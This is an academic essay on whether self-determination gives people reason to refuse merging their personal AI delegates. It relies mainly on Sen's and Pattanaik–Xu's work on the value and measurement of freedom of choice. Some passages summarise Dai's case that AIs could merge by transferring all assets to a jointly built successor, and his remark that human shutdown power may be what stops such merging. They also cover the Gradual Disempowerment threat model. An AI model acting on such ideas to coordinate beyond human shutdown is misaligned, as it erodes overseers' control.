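# Self-Determination as a Reason to Refuse a Merged AI Representative

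## Personal AI delegates and what it means for them to merge

A personal AI delegate is an AI agent that acts for one person, its principal, and takes instructions from that person alone. The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) define AI agents in roughly these terms, as autonomous software systems that pursue goals on behalf of human principals, and expect them to search, negotiate and transact in markets. If most people had a delegate, the delegates would constantly come into conflict over things like the price of a flat or the noise from a building site. They could bargain, or they could merge, which means that one agent replaces several and pursues a compromise among the goals of those agents' principals.

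Merging may well be more efficient, but a person could still hesitate to accept it. One obvious reason is the fear of a poor compromise, and a less obvious one is self-determination. A person may care about deciding how their own life goes, and may think a merged agent would take this away even if it delivered exactly what they would have chosen. Whether they are right is a question for the philosophy and economics of choice, and much of the work on it predates AI agents by decades.

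### What agents do for people now

Meta released a consumer agent called Muse in September 2026. Users give it their card numbers and home addresses so that it can book flights and restaurant tables (Mousicos, *Agentic AI*, 2026). The security firm HUMAN attributes 72% of daily AI-agent requests to Muse. About 84% of those requests go to product and search pages, so people seem to use agents more for browsing than for buying. What an agent can get for its user also depends on other companies. Walmart welcomes agents to its site, but *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon, which has its own shopping agents, asked Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant and then blocked Muse on grounds of security, privacy and transparency.

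Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) comes closer to a true delegate. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, recruited 69 of its employees and gave each a $100 budget and a Claude agent. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they liked to haggle. The agents then listed goods, made offers and closed deals with no further say from the employees, who exchanged the actual goods afterwards. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one that got an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Of the employees who answered the question, 46% said they would pay for such a service.

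The snowboard example suggests a limit on how well agents know their principals, which a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), measured. Employees gave away a book and, after a five-minute chat about their reading, sent an agent to find them another. The agent's ranking of ten books agreed with its principal's on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The market fell short of what it could have achieved mostly because the agents knew too little about their principals. Anthropic also found no policy or legal framework for AI models that transact on people's behalf.

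### Delegates as protection

The proposal to give everyone a delegate comes largely from a worry that people could lose power to AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden AI takeover. As AI replaces human labour and thinking, people have less influence through ordinary means such as voting and consumer choice. One remedy it recommends is to develop AI delegates that represent people's interests faithfully and can keep up with the competition that is pushing humans out.

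Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* offers a more hopeful version. The economist Ronald Coase argued that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by private agreement if bargaining were cheap. Bargaining is usually expensive because people have to find each other, negotiate and enforce what they agree. Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, expects personal agents to cut these transaction costs to almost nothing. The agent of a family whose child has asthma would post a higher price for diesel lorries entering the street, and a lorry's agent would pay the residents or take another route. The agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition against a factory. Governments or charities would fund a basic agent for people who could not afford a good one, much as governments fund public defenders.

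One of Krier's mechanisms goes part of the way towards a merger. Homeowners dealing with a developer each privately enter the lowest sum they would accept, and software combines these sums into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. However, the owners keep their property rights, and the pooling covers only one deal.

In *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, Kulveit (2025) doubts that delegates are enough, because companies and states will have AI representatives too and can spend far more on computing. At present a person can sometimes outwit a large company because the company also relies on human brains. A cheap personal model would probably lose to the best model a corporation can buy. Even with equal models, a company's agents can share information and strategy, while agents tied to thousands of people with different goals may struggle to act together. Kulveit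 still wants people to have delegates, which help at the margin, but thinks they also need something like a state whose purpose is to empower its citizens.

Project Deal offers some support for the first doubt. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel, and in two of the runs each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more on average as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. The same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 with a Haiku agent as the seller and $65 with an Opus agent. Yet people rated the fairness of their deals almost identically with either model (4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale), so those with the weaker agent apparently did not notice. The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, and a market that included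 real corporations could well be harsher.

If separate delegates cannot coordinate, one agent serving all their principals might do better. Kulveit does not propose this, but it is the natural next step for anyone who wants ordinary people to act as cohesively as a large company.

### How agents merge

In a short message to a mailing list in July 2008, *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai compared two ways for companies to cooperate (Dai, 2008). If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each side knows things the other does not. Merging avoids some of these costs but brings agency costs, the continuing losses that arise when an organisation's managers have different aims from its owners. Two AIs face the same choice, and Dai thought merging would suit them much better.

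The AIs begin by settling on a joint goal. Each has a utility function, a rule that assigns every possible outcome a number for how good it is by that AI's standards. If the two functions are u₁ and u₂, the joint goal is a weighted average:

U = w·u₁ + (1 − w)·u₂, where w lies between 0 and 1.

They then build a third AI to maximise U. Each original AI checks during construction that the new one has this goal, which Dai considered much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Finally, they transfer all their information and physical assets to it. If the original AIs also disagree about how likely events are, the new AI also uses a weighted average of their probabilities.

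After the transfer, there is nobody left to bargain with and no contract to enforce, and neither side can hide information from the other. The new AI's goal is checked only once, so there are no lasting agency costs. The AIs still have to bargain over the size of w, and Dai's message includes little about how they would settle it. Dai concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a single agent. AIs able to rewrite themselves could get the same effect without building a new AI if each adopted the common goal and a trusted third party verified the change.

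Dai returned to the subject in 2019 with *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, which adds that the ability to coordinate easily is probably an important part of an AI's competitiveness. An AI that cannot merge would then tend to fall behind, and a human's power to shut an AI down may be one thing that prevents it from merging.

Unlike Dai's AIs, which have goals of their own, delegates have the goals of their principals, the people they act for. When delegates merge, the principals' utility functions therefore go into the formula, and the merged agent receives whatever the principals had entrusted to their delegates, including money, passwords and authority to sign. Afterwards, no principal has an agent that takes instructions from them alone.

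*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) is the nearest present-day test of how much people would gain by merging their delegates. It simulates groups of users competing for a shared resource, and compares a single agent serving everyone with a team in which each user has their own agent. In one environment, 4 to 16 researchers share an overnight computing budget too small for all their jobs. With Claude Opus 5, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for teams whose agents could message one another and 7% for teams whose agents could not. Separate agents did worse in all four environments, though sometimes by much less. When four programmers competed to get code into a release before a deadline, separate agents achieved 81% and the single agent 92%. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a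 similar weakness, with agents working well when they use one another as tools but struggling with peers that have their own goals. The problem has reached commercial products. *Worse Together* points to DoorDash, where several people's agents can fill one group order, and to OpenAI's dots, which give each person an agent in a space they share with teammates.

These results are weaker evidence for merging than they may look. The single agent was a coordinator that read everyone's requests, and nobody combined utility functions or permanently handed over assets. Much of the gap also closed without a merger. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent told to rank the jobs by value, teams of Claude agents serving four or eight users beat the single agent, and each user still had their own agent. If something similar holds for real delegates, people who refuse to merge give up less than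 the full gap.

### The outcome-equivalent merger

Suppose Ana can live by the sea (a), in the city (b) or on a farm (c), and these are worth 10, 7 and 2 to her. Her own delegate would get her whichever option she picks, and she would pick option a. A merged agent would give her option a without her picking it.

Ana might do less well under an actual merger. Suppose only one house by the sea is free and Ben wants it too. The house is worth 9 to him, and his alternative, a flat in the city, is worth 3. With equal weights, the total is 10 + 3 = 13 if Ana gets the house and 7 + 9 = 16 if Ben does, so the merged agent gives it to Ben and Ana ends up in the city. She gets the house only if her weight is more than two thirds. Ana could sensibly refuse a merger on such terms. She could also refuse because she distrusts whoever built the merged agent, or because she expects it to misjudge her tastes,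 as the book-swapping agents often did.

All of these reasons concern what Ana would end up with, and we don't need a special theory of self-determination to explain them. To set them aside, we can suppose that the merger is outcome-equivalent, meaning that Ana gets exactly the result her own delegate would have got for her. That result includes any concessions the delegate would have made to Ben, so it may fall short of her ideal. There can still be a reason to merge even though Ana's home stays the same, because other people may gain or everyone may avoid having to bargain.

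Nobody could guarantee an outcome-equivalent merger in practice, but supposing one lets us hold the result fixed and vary only who decides. This separates two kinds of value that usually occur together. Choice has instrumental value when it leads to better results. For example, Ana knows her own tastes, so she will probably choose a better home for herself than an agent would. The intrinsic value of choice is whatever value it has apart from its results. In an outcome-equivalent merger, Ana loses no instrumental value as far as her home is concerned, so if she still has a reason to refuse, it must come from the intrinsic value of choosing.

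### The argument for refusing

The argument that she does have such a reason runs through four premises.

1. Deciding for oneself is worth something beyond its results.
2. A person with a delegate of their own still decides in the relevant sense.
3. A merger takes some of this away, even if the result is the same.
4. Neither the merged agent's conduct nor the person's consent makes good the loss.

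It follows that a principal can have a reason to refuse an outcome-equivalent merger.

The economist Amartya Sen has defended a view close to premise 1, against the common assumption in economics that options matter only for the results people get from them. Someone who accepts that assumption can reject the argument here, because on their view Ana has lost nothing.

Premise 2 is easy to accept for Ana, who names a home and gets it, but harder to accept for the employees in Project Deal, who gave instructions once and then watched. Their asking prices affected what their goods sold for, but an instruction to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to prices once Anthropic controlled for those asking prices. A person can therefore have their own agent and still decide rather little. The argument depends on a delegate that carries out its principal's choices, and a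 person whose delegate makes the choices itself may have less to lose in a merger.

Ana lives by the sea with or without the merger, so the loss in premise 3 must lie in how she came to live there. A supporter of merging could reply to premise 4 in two ways. The merged agent could ask Ana where she wants to live and act on her answer, in which case it is unclear what she has lost. Or Ana could freely agree to the merger, which would itself be an exercise of self-determination. Each reply might work for only some mergers.

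Self-determination gives people a reason to refuse a merger, but other reasons can outweigh it. If Dai is right about competition, people whose delegates stay out of mergers may fall behind people whose delegates join. If a merged agent could resist the corporate agents that worry Kulveit, and Ana's own delegate could not, she would probably do better to accept the merged agent. The argument would then imply only that she gives up something valuable by doing so.

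## Sen's case that choosing has value apart from what is chosen

Premise 1, that deciding for oneself is worth something beyond its results, conflicts with the way economists usually value options. A shopper's budget set contains every combination of goods she can afford at current prices. It looks like a description of her freedom, but in standard consumer theory it is worth only as much to her as the best combination in it. This is the indirect utility rule. If S is an option set and u(x) is what option x is worth to the person choosing, then:

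V(S) = the largest u(x) for any x in S.

Ana's best option is the home by the sea, so V({a, b, c}) = 10. If the city and the farm become unavailable, V({a}) is still 10.

In *Freedom of Choice*, a lecture to the European Economic Association, Sen (1987) criticized this way of thinking. Under the rule, a consumer who lost every option except the best would count as exactly as well off as before. Sen accepted that this makes sense if choice has only instrumental value, but doubted that economists had good grounds for assuming that it does.

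Each side of the disagreement includes thinkers from the political left and right. Milton Friedman defended free markets mainly because freedom is productive, and the socialist economists Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner justified individual choice by its effects on how resources are allocated. James Buchanan, who also defended markets, and Karl Marx both valued freedom for its own sake. Sen also cites the economist John Hicks, who thought that Adam Smith and his successors had treated efficiency as only a secondary argument for economic freedom.

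Sen separates three questions: how much freedom a person has, how much that freedom matters to their well-being, and how much it should count when we judge a society or an action. He argues that a smaller option set can reduce someone's freedom even if they would have chosen the same thing anyway, and he calls the common assumption that it can't a non sequitur. Ana has less freedom with {a} than with {a, b, c}, even if she turns out to be no worse off. Someone could also hold that she loses no well-being but that a society is worse if it decides for people. Premise 1 could be true on either ground, though Ana's reason to refuse a merger is more straightforward if the loss is hers.

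### Choosing as part of the result

Sen judges how people's lives are going by their functionings, the things they manage to do or be, such as eating well or moving about freely. Choosing may itself be an important functioning. Aristotle thought the ability to choose helps distinguish people from animals, which act voluntarily but don't choose. If choosing is valuable in this way, Ana benefits from picking her home as well as from having it, and she loses the benefit of picking when *a* is her only option.

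Sen instead builds the choice into the description of what Ana gets, writing x/S for option x chosen from set S. Her home is a/{a, b, c} if she picks it from three and a/{a} if it is all she can have, and he counts these as different achievements. Sen calls such descriptions "refined", and his main example is fasting. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving may eat equally little, but only someone who could eat can fast. If the food disappears, the person who was fasting has lost something, even though they weren't going to eat it.

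Sen considers the difference between the two approaches largely formal. Suppose choosing is worth 2 to Ana. We can say that she gets 10 from the home and 2 from choosing it, or that a/{a, b, c} is worth 12 and a/{a} is worth 10. Either way, she should refuse a merger that leads to the same outcome unless it brings her something else worth more than 2.

Why think the number is 2 and not 0? Much of Sen's argument is conditional: if choosing has intrinsic value, then people lose something when their option sets shrink. Fasting is good evidence that the condition sometimes holds, but it is an unusual activity, because a person can fast only by turning down available food. Boycotts and vows of poverty also depend on having an alternative. A bedroom, however, is just as warm if it is the only one available. Living by the sea falls in between. If Ana turned down a career in the city for it, her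 life there expresses a commitment that it wouldn't express if she had no alternative. If she just likes the view, it would be the same without an alternative.

Schmidt (2025), in *Do We Have Too Much Choice?*, defends expanding choice by citing a more general argument from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. Exercising agency involves rejecting options, which a person with only one option can't do. When Ana picks the sea, she also decides against the city and the farm, so more of how her life turns out is her own doing. This applies to every decision, though it is hard to believe that rejecting a second brand of bottled water has much value.

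Sen also cites the defeat of Indira Gandhi's government, which imposed emergency rule on India and then lost the election it called to legitimise that rule. This suggests to Sen that even very poor voters cared about political freedom. But the government had also sterilised many people by force, and voters had practical reasons to want a free press and an opposition, which Sen himself credits with pushing Indian governments to prevent famines. The election result is therefore weak evidence that people valued freedom for its own sake.

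### Property α

Refined options pose a problem for Property α, a condition that economists commonly use to test whether choices are rational. If a person chooses x from a set of options, Property α requires them to choose x again when some of the other options are removed. For example, a diner who picks fish from a menu of fish, pasta and steak shouldn't switch to pasta because the kitchen has run out of steak.

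Someone who fasts may violate Property α. They choose to eat nothing when the options are nothing, a small ration and a full meal. If the full meal is no longer available, eating nothing no longer means turning down a normal meal, and they may take the ration. Sen's other example is a reader who prefers *The Times* to other newspapers and to no newspaper. If the government forbids people to read anything except *The Times*, this reader may read a different paper in defiance, or none if they can't get another. Under Property α, they should keep reading *The Times*. Neither person seems irrational, because each cares about what options they are choosing from.

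Refined descriptions remove the conflict, but they also make Property α trivial. If S contains x, y and z, its refined options are x/S, y/S and z/S. If T contains x and y, its refined options are x/T and y/T. The sets no longer share any options, so Property α never applies, and every possible pattern of choices is consistent with it. Sen admits that in this form the condition "demands nothing at all".

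A sceptic can use this admission against Sen. If we may redescribe options freely, we can make any behaviour look like the pursuit of some outcome. We could say that the diner who switched to pasta prefers pasta-when-there-is-no-steak. Similarly, anyone who dislikes mergers can say that a home from a merged agent is a different home, but saying so doesn't explain their objection.

John Broome, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), proposes that we treat two outcomes as different only if the difference could make it rational to prefer one to the other. Fasting passes this test, because going hungry expresses devotion or protest only if there is food to give up. The diner would have to supply a reason. Broome's test answers the sceptic, but it also means that Sen's notation can't show that choosing has value, because we need some reason to think it does before we write a/{a, b, c} and a/{a} as different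 outcomes. For Ana's home, the reason would have to be something like Hurka's argument, or the commitment she expresses by turning down the city.

We can also test claims about refined options. If Ana values a/{a, b, c} at 12 and a/{a} at 10, she should be willing to give up something worth up to 2 to keep the city and the farm available, even though she doesn't intend to live in either. If she won't, choosing is worth less to her than she claimed.

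### How the result comes about

Sen later distinguished culmination outcomes from comprehensive outcomes. A culmination outcome is the final state of affairs, apart from how it came about, such as Ana living by the sea. A comprehensive outcome also includes the process, such as who made the choice and what else they could have chosen. An outcome-equivalent merger keeps the culmination outcome the same but changes the comprehensive outcome. Without this distinction, such a merger would seem impossible if results included the set Ana chose from, because choosing a when it is the only option (a/{a}) differs from choosing it out of three (a/{a, b, c}).

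Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, argues that people's preferences may depend on the process of choice, including who does the choosing. A guest at a garden party might be delighted if the host put them in the most comfortable chair, but too polite to take it themselves. The chair is the same either way, so the guest's preference for having someone else decide must be about comprehensive outcomes, which include the process of choice. Ana might feel the same about the last free house by the sea if she knows that Ben wants it too, and she might be relieved to have a merged agent give it to her. Caring about the process can therefore be a reason to merge.

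Sen also distinguishes two aspects of freedom. The opportunity aspect is a person's ability to achieve what they value, and the process aspect is whether they decide without being forced by others. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009) he imagines Kim, who wants to spend Sunday at home. If thugs drag Kim out and throw him in a gutter, he loses both aspects. If they instead order him to stay indoors and threaten to punish him if he leaves, he spends Sunday where he wanted to, but not freely. He has also lost an opportunity if we describe it as choosing to stay home when he could go out, but not if we describe it only as being at home.

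Kim's Sunday indoors resembles an outcome-equivalent merger because he ends up where he would have been anyway. But much of what is wrong in Kim's case comes from the thugs, who have no right to give him orders and would hurt him if he changed his mind. A merged agent could find Ana a home by the sea without threatening her. Someone appalled by what happens to Kim might feel only mild regret about Ana, so the example supports premise 1 less than it first appears to.

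### Benefits that nobody chooses

The philosopher G. A. Cohen complained that Sen has an "athletic" picture of the good life, in which people do well only through their own active choices. Cohen thought this "overestimates the place of freedom and activity in well-being". Clean water protects people who never think about it, and the sea air will be as good for Ana whoever picked the house.

Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, thinks Cohen has misread Sen, who cares about decisive preference rather than decisive choice. A person has decisive choice when their own act of choosing settles what happens, and decisive preference when what they would choose settles it, even if they do nothing. Doctors serve an unconscious patient's liberty when they withhold a treatment because the patient didn't want it. Police who keep the streets safe likewise serve the liberty of people who don't want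 to be mugged, even though the police are in control and the pedestrians don't have to act.

Pettit's reply helps Sen more than it helps Ana. If she only needs her preference to settle where she lives, a merged agent that puts her by the sea because she prefers it may leave her freedom intact. She would have to show that the merger breaks the connection between her preference and her home, which depends on what it takes to control a result. Cohen's charge doesn't refute Premise 1 either way, because the premise is a more modest claim than the one he attacks. Most of what makes a life go well could arrive without anyone choosing it, and deciding could still add something.

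Pettit also thinks a preference isn't decisive if it depends on someone else's favour. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who, on a whim, gives his poor subjects plentiful food, excellent teachers and flights to the best hospitals abroad. Cohen counts anything a person has as something they have access to, however they came to have it. Pettit objects that the ruler could withdraw everything whenever he liked, and that his subjects might start flattering him to prevent this. They would still depend on his favour if he let them decide whether to use the hospitals. Ana would have the same problem with a merged agent that could stop serving her at will, even if it let her pick her own home.

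Begon (2016) answers Cohen differently, arguing that capabilities (the functionings open to a person) can be the right measure of what a just society should equalize without being a complete account of well-being. Ana might then have a fair claim to choose her own home even if choosing doesn't improve her life. Such a claim protects her if she wants to refuse a merger, but it doesn't give her a reason to want to refuse.

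### When more choice is worse

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin argues in *Is more choice better than less?* (1988) that an extra option can do harm, even if a person who doesn't want it can ignore it. Decisions take time and effort. Once people have an option, others can also hold them responsible for not taking it, or pressure them to take it. Green (2012), in *Dworkin on choice*, applies the argument to privacy, where control over information about oneself can be a disadvantage. For example, a job applicant who may choose whether to show an employer their medical records reveals something by refusing.

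Giving an option to one person also usually means giving it to everyone. John Rawls held that each person should have the most extensive basic liberty compatible with a similar liberty for others. He answered the objection that many people want less liberty than this by saying that they needn't use what they get. As Green explains, Dworkin objected that someone who never pollutes can still oppose a liberty to pollute, because other people will use it. Personal delegates raise the same problem. Ana can probably keep hers only if Ben can keep his, and she may prefer that neither of them had one if the two delegates would spend months fighting over the house.

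These drawbacks are nearly all instrumental. They show that the drawbacks of choosing can outweigh its value, which premise 1 allows. Dworkin also asks whether people should have more options, while a merger could leave Ana with only one. Schmidt describes a popular view in political philosophy that expanding choice matters only up to roughly the level that well-off people in rich countries enjoy. Schmidt thinks societies should aim far higher, and Wall, in *Autonomy and Options*, also argues that having an adequate range of options requires considerably more than people commonly suppose. Even on the view Schmidt rejects, a single option is far too few.

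Dworkin does think it intrinsically valuable for others to recognise a person as capable of making choices, and he thinks having the choices themselves matters less. Someone can recognise Ana in this way and still make a decision for her, for instance because she asked them to. If Dworkin is right, Ana might lose nothing of intrinsic value in a merger she freely agreed to, but she would probably lose something in one that other people arranged without asking her.

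### Valuing freedom as such

Ian Carter, in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), separates the value of particular options from the value of freedom as such. Ana's freedom to live on a farm has little specific value, because she doesn't want to live on one. Its non-specific value is what having options is worth to her, whatever those options are. Similarly, people want money both for particular purchases and to satisfy desires they don't have yet. Sen disagrees with Carter. As Pettit notes, Sen thinks the value of being free to choose between two things depends on how one values those things.

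Non-specific value can be instrumental rather than intrinsic. Ana's tastes may change, and Schmidt points out that people typically underestimate how much their own tastes will change. These are good reasons to keep options open in ordinary life, but they give her no reason to refuse an outcome-equivalent merger. If she comes to prefer the farm in ten years, her own delegate would move her there and, by supposition, the merged agent would too.

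However, giving Ana the same home doesn't give her the same experience of finding it. A person who has compared homes, and perhaps regretted one or two, may understand their own tastes better and make wiser decisions later. Schmidt counts this kind of learning among the benefits of choice, along with the fun of trying things out. Ana could therefore have a good reason to go on deciding for herself even if choice has no intrinsic value. The reason would be strongest for someone young or new to a decision, and weak for someone who has made it many times.

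Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, also raises a logical objection to the view that facing certain option sets is valuable in itself because of the freedom they offer. On this view, someone who may buy insurance or skip it has something that someone who must buy it lacks. Gustafsson argues that five conditions should hold if the view is right, and that they can't all hold together. One is that a set offers some intrinsically valuable freedom whenever rational people could differ about which of its options is best. Ana's set offers such freedom by this condition, since plenty of rational people prefer cities or farms.

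Someone who accepts premise 1 could give up one of the other conditions, or could say that the value lies in deciding rather than in the set of options a person faces. But a defender of Sen who gives the second reply still has to explain whether Ana decides more when she picks her home from twenty options than from two.

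## Measuring freedom by counting options: the Pattanaik–Xu theorem

We need a way to measure freedom of choice to say whether Ana decides more when she can pick from twenty homes than from two. Starting in the 1980s, economists tried to rank sets of options by how much freedom they offer, and some wanted a ranking that ignores the person's preferences. They reasoned that if freedom matters apart from its results, then how much freedom Ana has shouldn't depend on how much she likes those results.

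The obvious way to measure freedom is to count a person's options. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, describe an early version by the philosopher Hillel Steiner, who measured the share of a fixed list of actions that a person is free to perform. Someone free to perform six actions out of ten scores 0.6. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proved that anyone who accepts three plausible axioms must measure freedom by counting options.

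### The axioms and the theorem

Let A ≽ B mean that set A offers at least as much freedom as set B, A ≻ B that it offers more, and A ∼ B that the two offer the same amount. Every set is finite and contains at least one option, and x and y are any two different options.

1. Indifference between no-choice situations: {x} ∼ {y}. A person with a single option has no choice to make, so all one-option sets offer the same freedom.
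2. Strict monotonicity: {x, y} ≻ {x}. Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
3. Independence: if x belongs to neither A nor B, then A ≽ B exactly when A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x}. Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change how they rank, and neither does taking it away again.

The ranking must also be transitive, so that if A offers at least as much freedom as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem is that only one transitive ranking satisfies the three axioms. If |A| is the number of options in A, then:

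A ≽ B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|.

### The proof

Counting clearly satisfies the axioms, so the proof must show that no other ranking does. To show the method, we need only Ana's three homes: the sea (a), the city (b) and the farm (c).

The one-home sets {a}, {b} and {c} tie by the first axiom. Since {b} ∼ {c}, adding a to both gives {a, b} ∼ {a, c} by independence. Since {a} ∼ {c}, adding b to both gives {a, b} ∼ {b, c}, so all three pairs tie. Strict monotonicity ranks {a, b} above {a}, and given these ties, every pair ranks above every one-home set. Strict monotonicity also gives {a, c} ≻ {a}, and adding b to both sides gives {a, b, c} ≻ {a, b}. The full set therefore ranks first, followed by the pairs and then the one-home sets.

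For larger sets, the proof uses induction, showing that if the claim holds for sets of one size, it also holds for the next size up. Suppose that all sets with n options tie, and let A and B each have n + 1 options. If A and B share an option, removing it from both leaves two sets of n options, which tie. By independence, they still tie when the shared option is put back.

If A and B share no options, we can compare each with a third set that overlaps both. Suppose Ana could also live on a houseboat (d) or in a cabin (e), and we want to compare {a, b} with {d, e}. The set {a, d} shares an option with each of them, so it ties with both, and by transitivity {a, b} and {d, e} tie. For larger sets, replacing one member of B with a member of A gives a set that overlaps both. Since single options tie, pairs tie, and therefore triples do, and so on.

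The remaining case is that A has more options than B. We choose a subset F of A with as many options as B, so F ties with B. We then add the other members of A to F one at a time. If g is the next option to add and f is already in F, strict monotonicity gives {f, g} ≻ {f}, and adding the rest of F to both sides gives F ∪ {g} ≻ F. Each addition increases freedom, so A ranks above B.

### Paradise and misery

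If we measure freedom by counting options, {a, b, c} ranks above {a} however good a is. A merger that leaves Ana with only the home by the sea therefore reduces her freedom, even if she would have picked that home anyway. But counting also gives the same rank to a merged agent that delivers paradise and one that delivers misery, because each leaves her with one option. It even ranks a choice between two miserable homes above paradise alone.

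This is less absurd than it sounds, because the ranking concerns only freedom. Someone may have equally little choice in two situations and be far happier in one of them. It would be absurd to decide whether to merge by counting options alone. The theorem also gives only an order, so Ana can't conclude from it that going from three homes to one would take away two thirds of her freedom.

Pattanaik and Xu didn't recommend counting either. They called it a "naive principle", and van Hees (2004) says in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that they saw their result as a sort of impossibility theorem. Each axiom looks acceptable, but together they lead to a measure that is too crude, so we have to reject at least one of them.

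Counting options also has practical problems. A shopper's budget set usually contains infinitely many combinations of goods, so Pattanaik and Xu later had to replace the number of options with something like the volume they fill. It can also be unclear what a person's options are. Barberà and colleagues credit the economist Kaushik Basu with pointing out that when results depend on what several people do, a person can choose an action but not an outcome. Ana can bid for the last available house by the sea, but whether she gets it depends partly on Ben, so it is hard to say whether the house is one of her options. In 2001, Barberà and colleagues knew of no published work that settled how to define an option set in such cases.

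### Near-identical options

Pattanaik and Xu thought independence was the axiom to give up. Suppose one traveller can go only by train and another only in a blue car. The first axiom implies that they have equal freedom. If both can also use a red car, independence implies that {train, red car} and {blue car, red car} still offer equal freedom, although the second traveller can choose only the colour of the car.

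Ana has the same complaint if her options are two identical flats on one corridor. The count depends on how finely we describe the options, so whoever writes the list can inflate the count. A merged agent could offer her the house by the sea in forty paint colours, and she would then have far more freedom, measured by counting, than if she could choose between the sea, the city and the farm.

Most people may be less troubled by this than theorists are. In *Freedom Counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,902 people in ten countries about two men who needed a low-risk operation and had different insurance plans. Each plan covered one to three hospitals, each with percentage ratings for staff and comfort, and participants judged which man had more freedom of choice. When only one plan included a third hospital, 75% thought that plan offered more freedom if the third hospital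 was clearly different from the first two, and 73% thought so even if it was almost identical to them.

One comparison resembled the example of the train and the cars. Both plans covered the same hospital and a second one, which was fairly similar to the first in one plan and quite different in the other. Only 16% thought the more varied plan offered more freedom, and 63% thought both offered the same amount. But hospitals with similar ratings still have separate locations and staff, so this test is less extreme than one using two cars that differ only in their paint.

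### Measuring variety

In *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000), Pattanaik and Xu repaired their measure by counting kinds of option. We first decide which pairs of options are similar. We then sort each set into as few groups as possible, so that all the options in a group are similar to one another, and rank the sets by their number of groups. The two cars form one group, while the train and the red car form two, so by this measure the traveller with the train has more freedom.

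Similarity doesn't always carry over from one pair to the next. A fishing village may be similar to a seaside town, and the town to a port city, even though the village and the city aren't similar. These three homes form two groups, because the town can be grouped with either of the others but all three can't be grouped together. The repair drops independence in its original form but keeps the first axiom. Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, uses that axiom as one of three conditions to characterise the new ranking.

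Van Hees objects that similarity comes in degrees. A blue train is more like a red bus than like a glass of red wine. If we classify all three as dissimilar, we are again only counting options, so the train and the bus offer exactly as much freedom as the train and the wine.

The natural next step is to measure how far apart options are, but this is hard. Van Hees considers holidays in Greece that last one, two, three or four weeks, and takes the distance between two holidays to be the difference in their lengths. He replaces independence with a rule about distance. If two sets offer equal freedom, a new option adds more to the set it is further from. If one set offers more freedom, it still does after the new option is added to both, as long as the option is at least as far from it as from the other set. The distance from an option to a set can be measured as the distance to the set's closest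 member.

By the first axiom, {1} ∼ {4}. The three-week holiday is two weeks away from the first set and one week from the second, so adding it to both gives {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}. The two-week holiday is one week away from each of these new sets, so adding it gives {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}. Adding the same holidays in the opposite order reverses the ranking. The two-week holiday is further from {4} than from {1}, so {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}, and adding the three-week holiday gives {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}. Each set then offers more freedom than the other, which is a contradiction. Van Hees tried several ways of measuring distance from a set, including by its furthest member, and found impossibility results for each.

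In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) instead measures the range of a set. She treats options as points in a space, where one axis might be a home's distance from the sea and the other its number of neighbours. A set's range is its convex hull, the shape a rubber band stretched around the points would make. A new option increases freedom only if it falls outside this shape. If the sea, the city and the farm form a triangle, a suburb inside it adds no freedom. One set offers at least as much freedom as another if its shape can cover the other's after we slide or flip it. If neither shape can cover the other, Klemisch-Ahlert leaves the two sets unranked.

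She defends ignoring the middle partly because people who choose many times can average their choices. Averaging works better for groceries than for homes. If Ana spent alternate months by the sea and on the farm, she still wouldn't know what it is like to live halfway between them.

Klemisch-Ahlert also argues that freedom of speech depends mainly on the most extreme opinions people may express. Van Hees replies that a country which permits only the far left and the far right would then have as much freedom of speech as one that also permits everything between them, and more than one that bans only the far right. Klemisch-Ahlert accepts that the number of options often matters as well as their range, and offers three ways to combine the two. The first ranks two sets only when both measures agree, the second compares number first and uses range to break ties, and the third compares range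 first and uses number to break ties. None of these is clearly right for every decision, and Ian Carter, the defender of freedom as such, denies that variety should affect the measurement of freedom at all.

### One option, good or bad

Sen thought the problem began with the first axiom. In an example that Barberà and colleagues quote, he wants to walk home from the office. In one case he may only hop home on one leg, and in the other he may only walk. He has one option each time, but he finds it absurd to say that he has as much effective freedom in the first case as in the second. Strict monotonicity faces a similar objection, because permission to hop hardly makes Sen freer if he can already walk home.

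A defender of the axiom can answer that the walker is better off than the hopper but no freer. Van Hees takes roughly this position. He thinks preferences matter to what freedom is worth, but we don't need them to say how much of it a person has.

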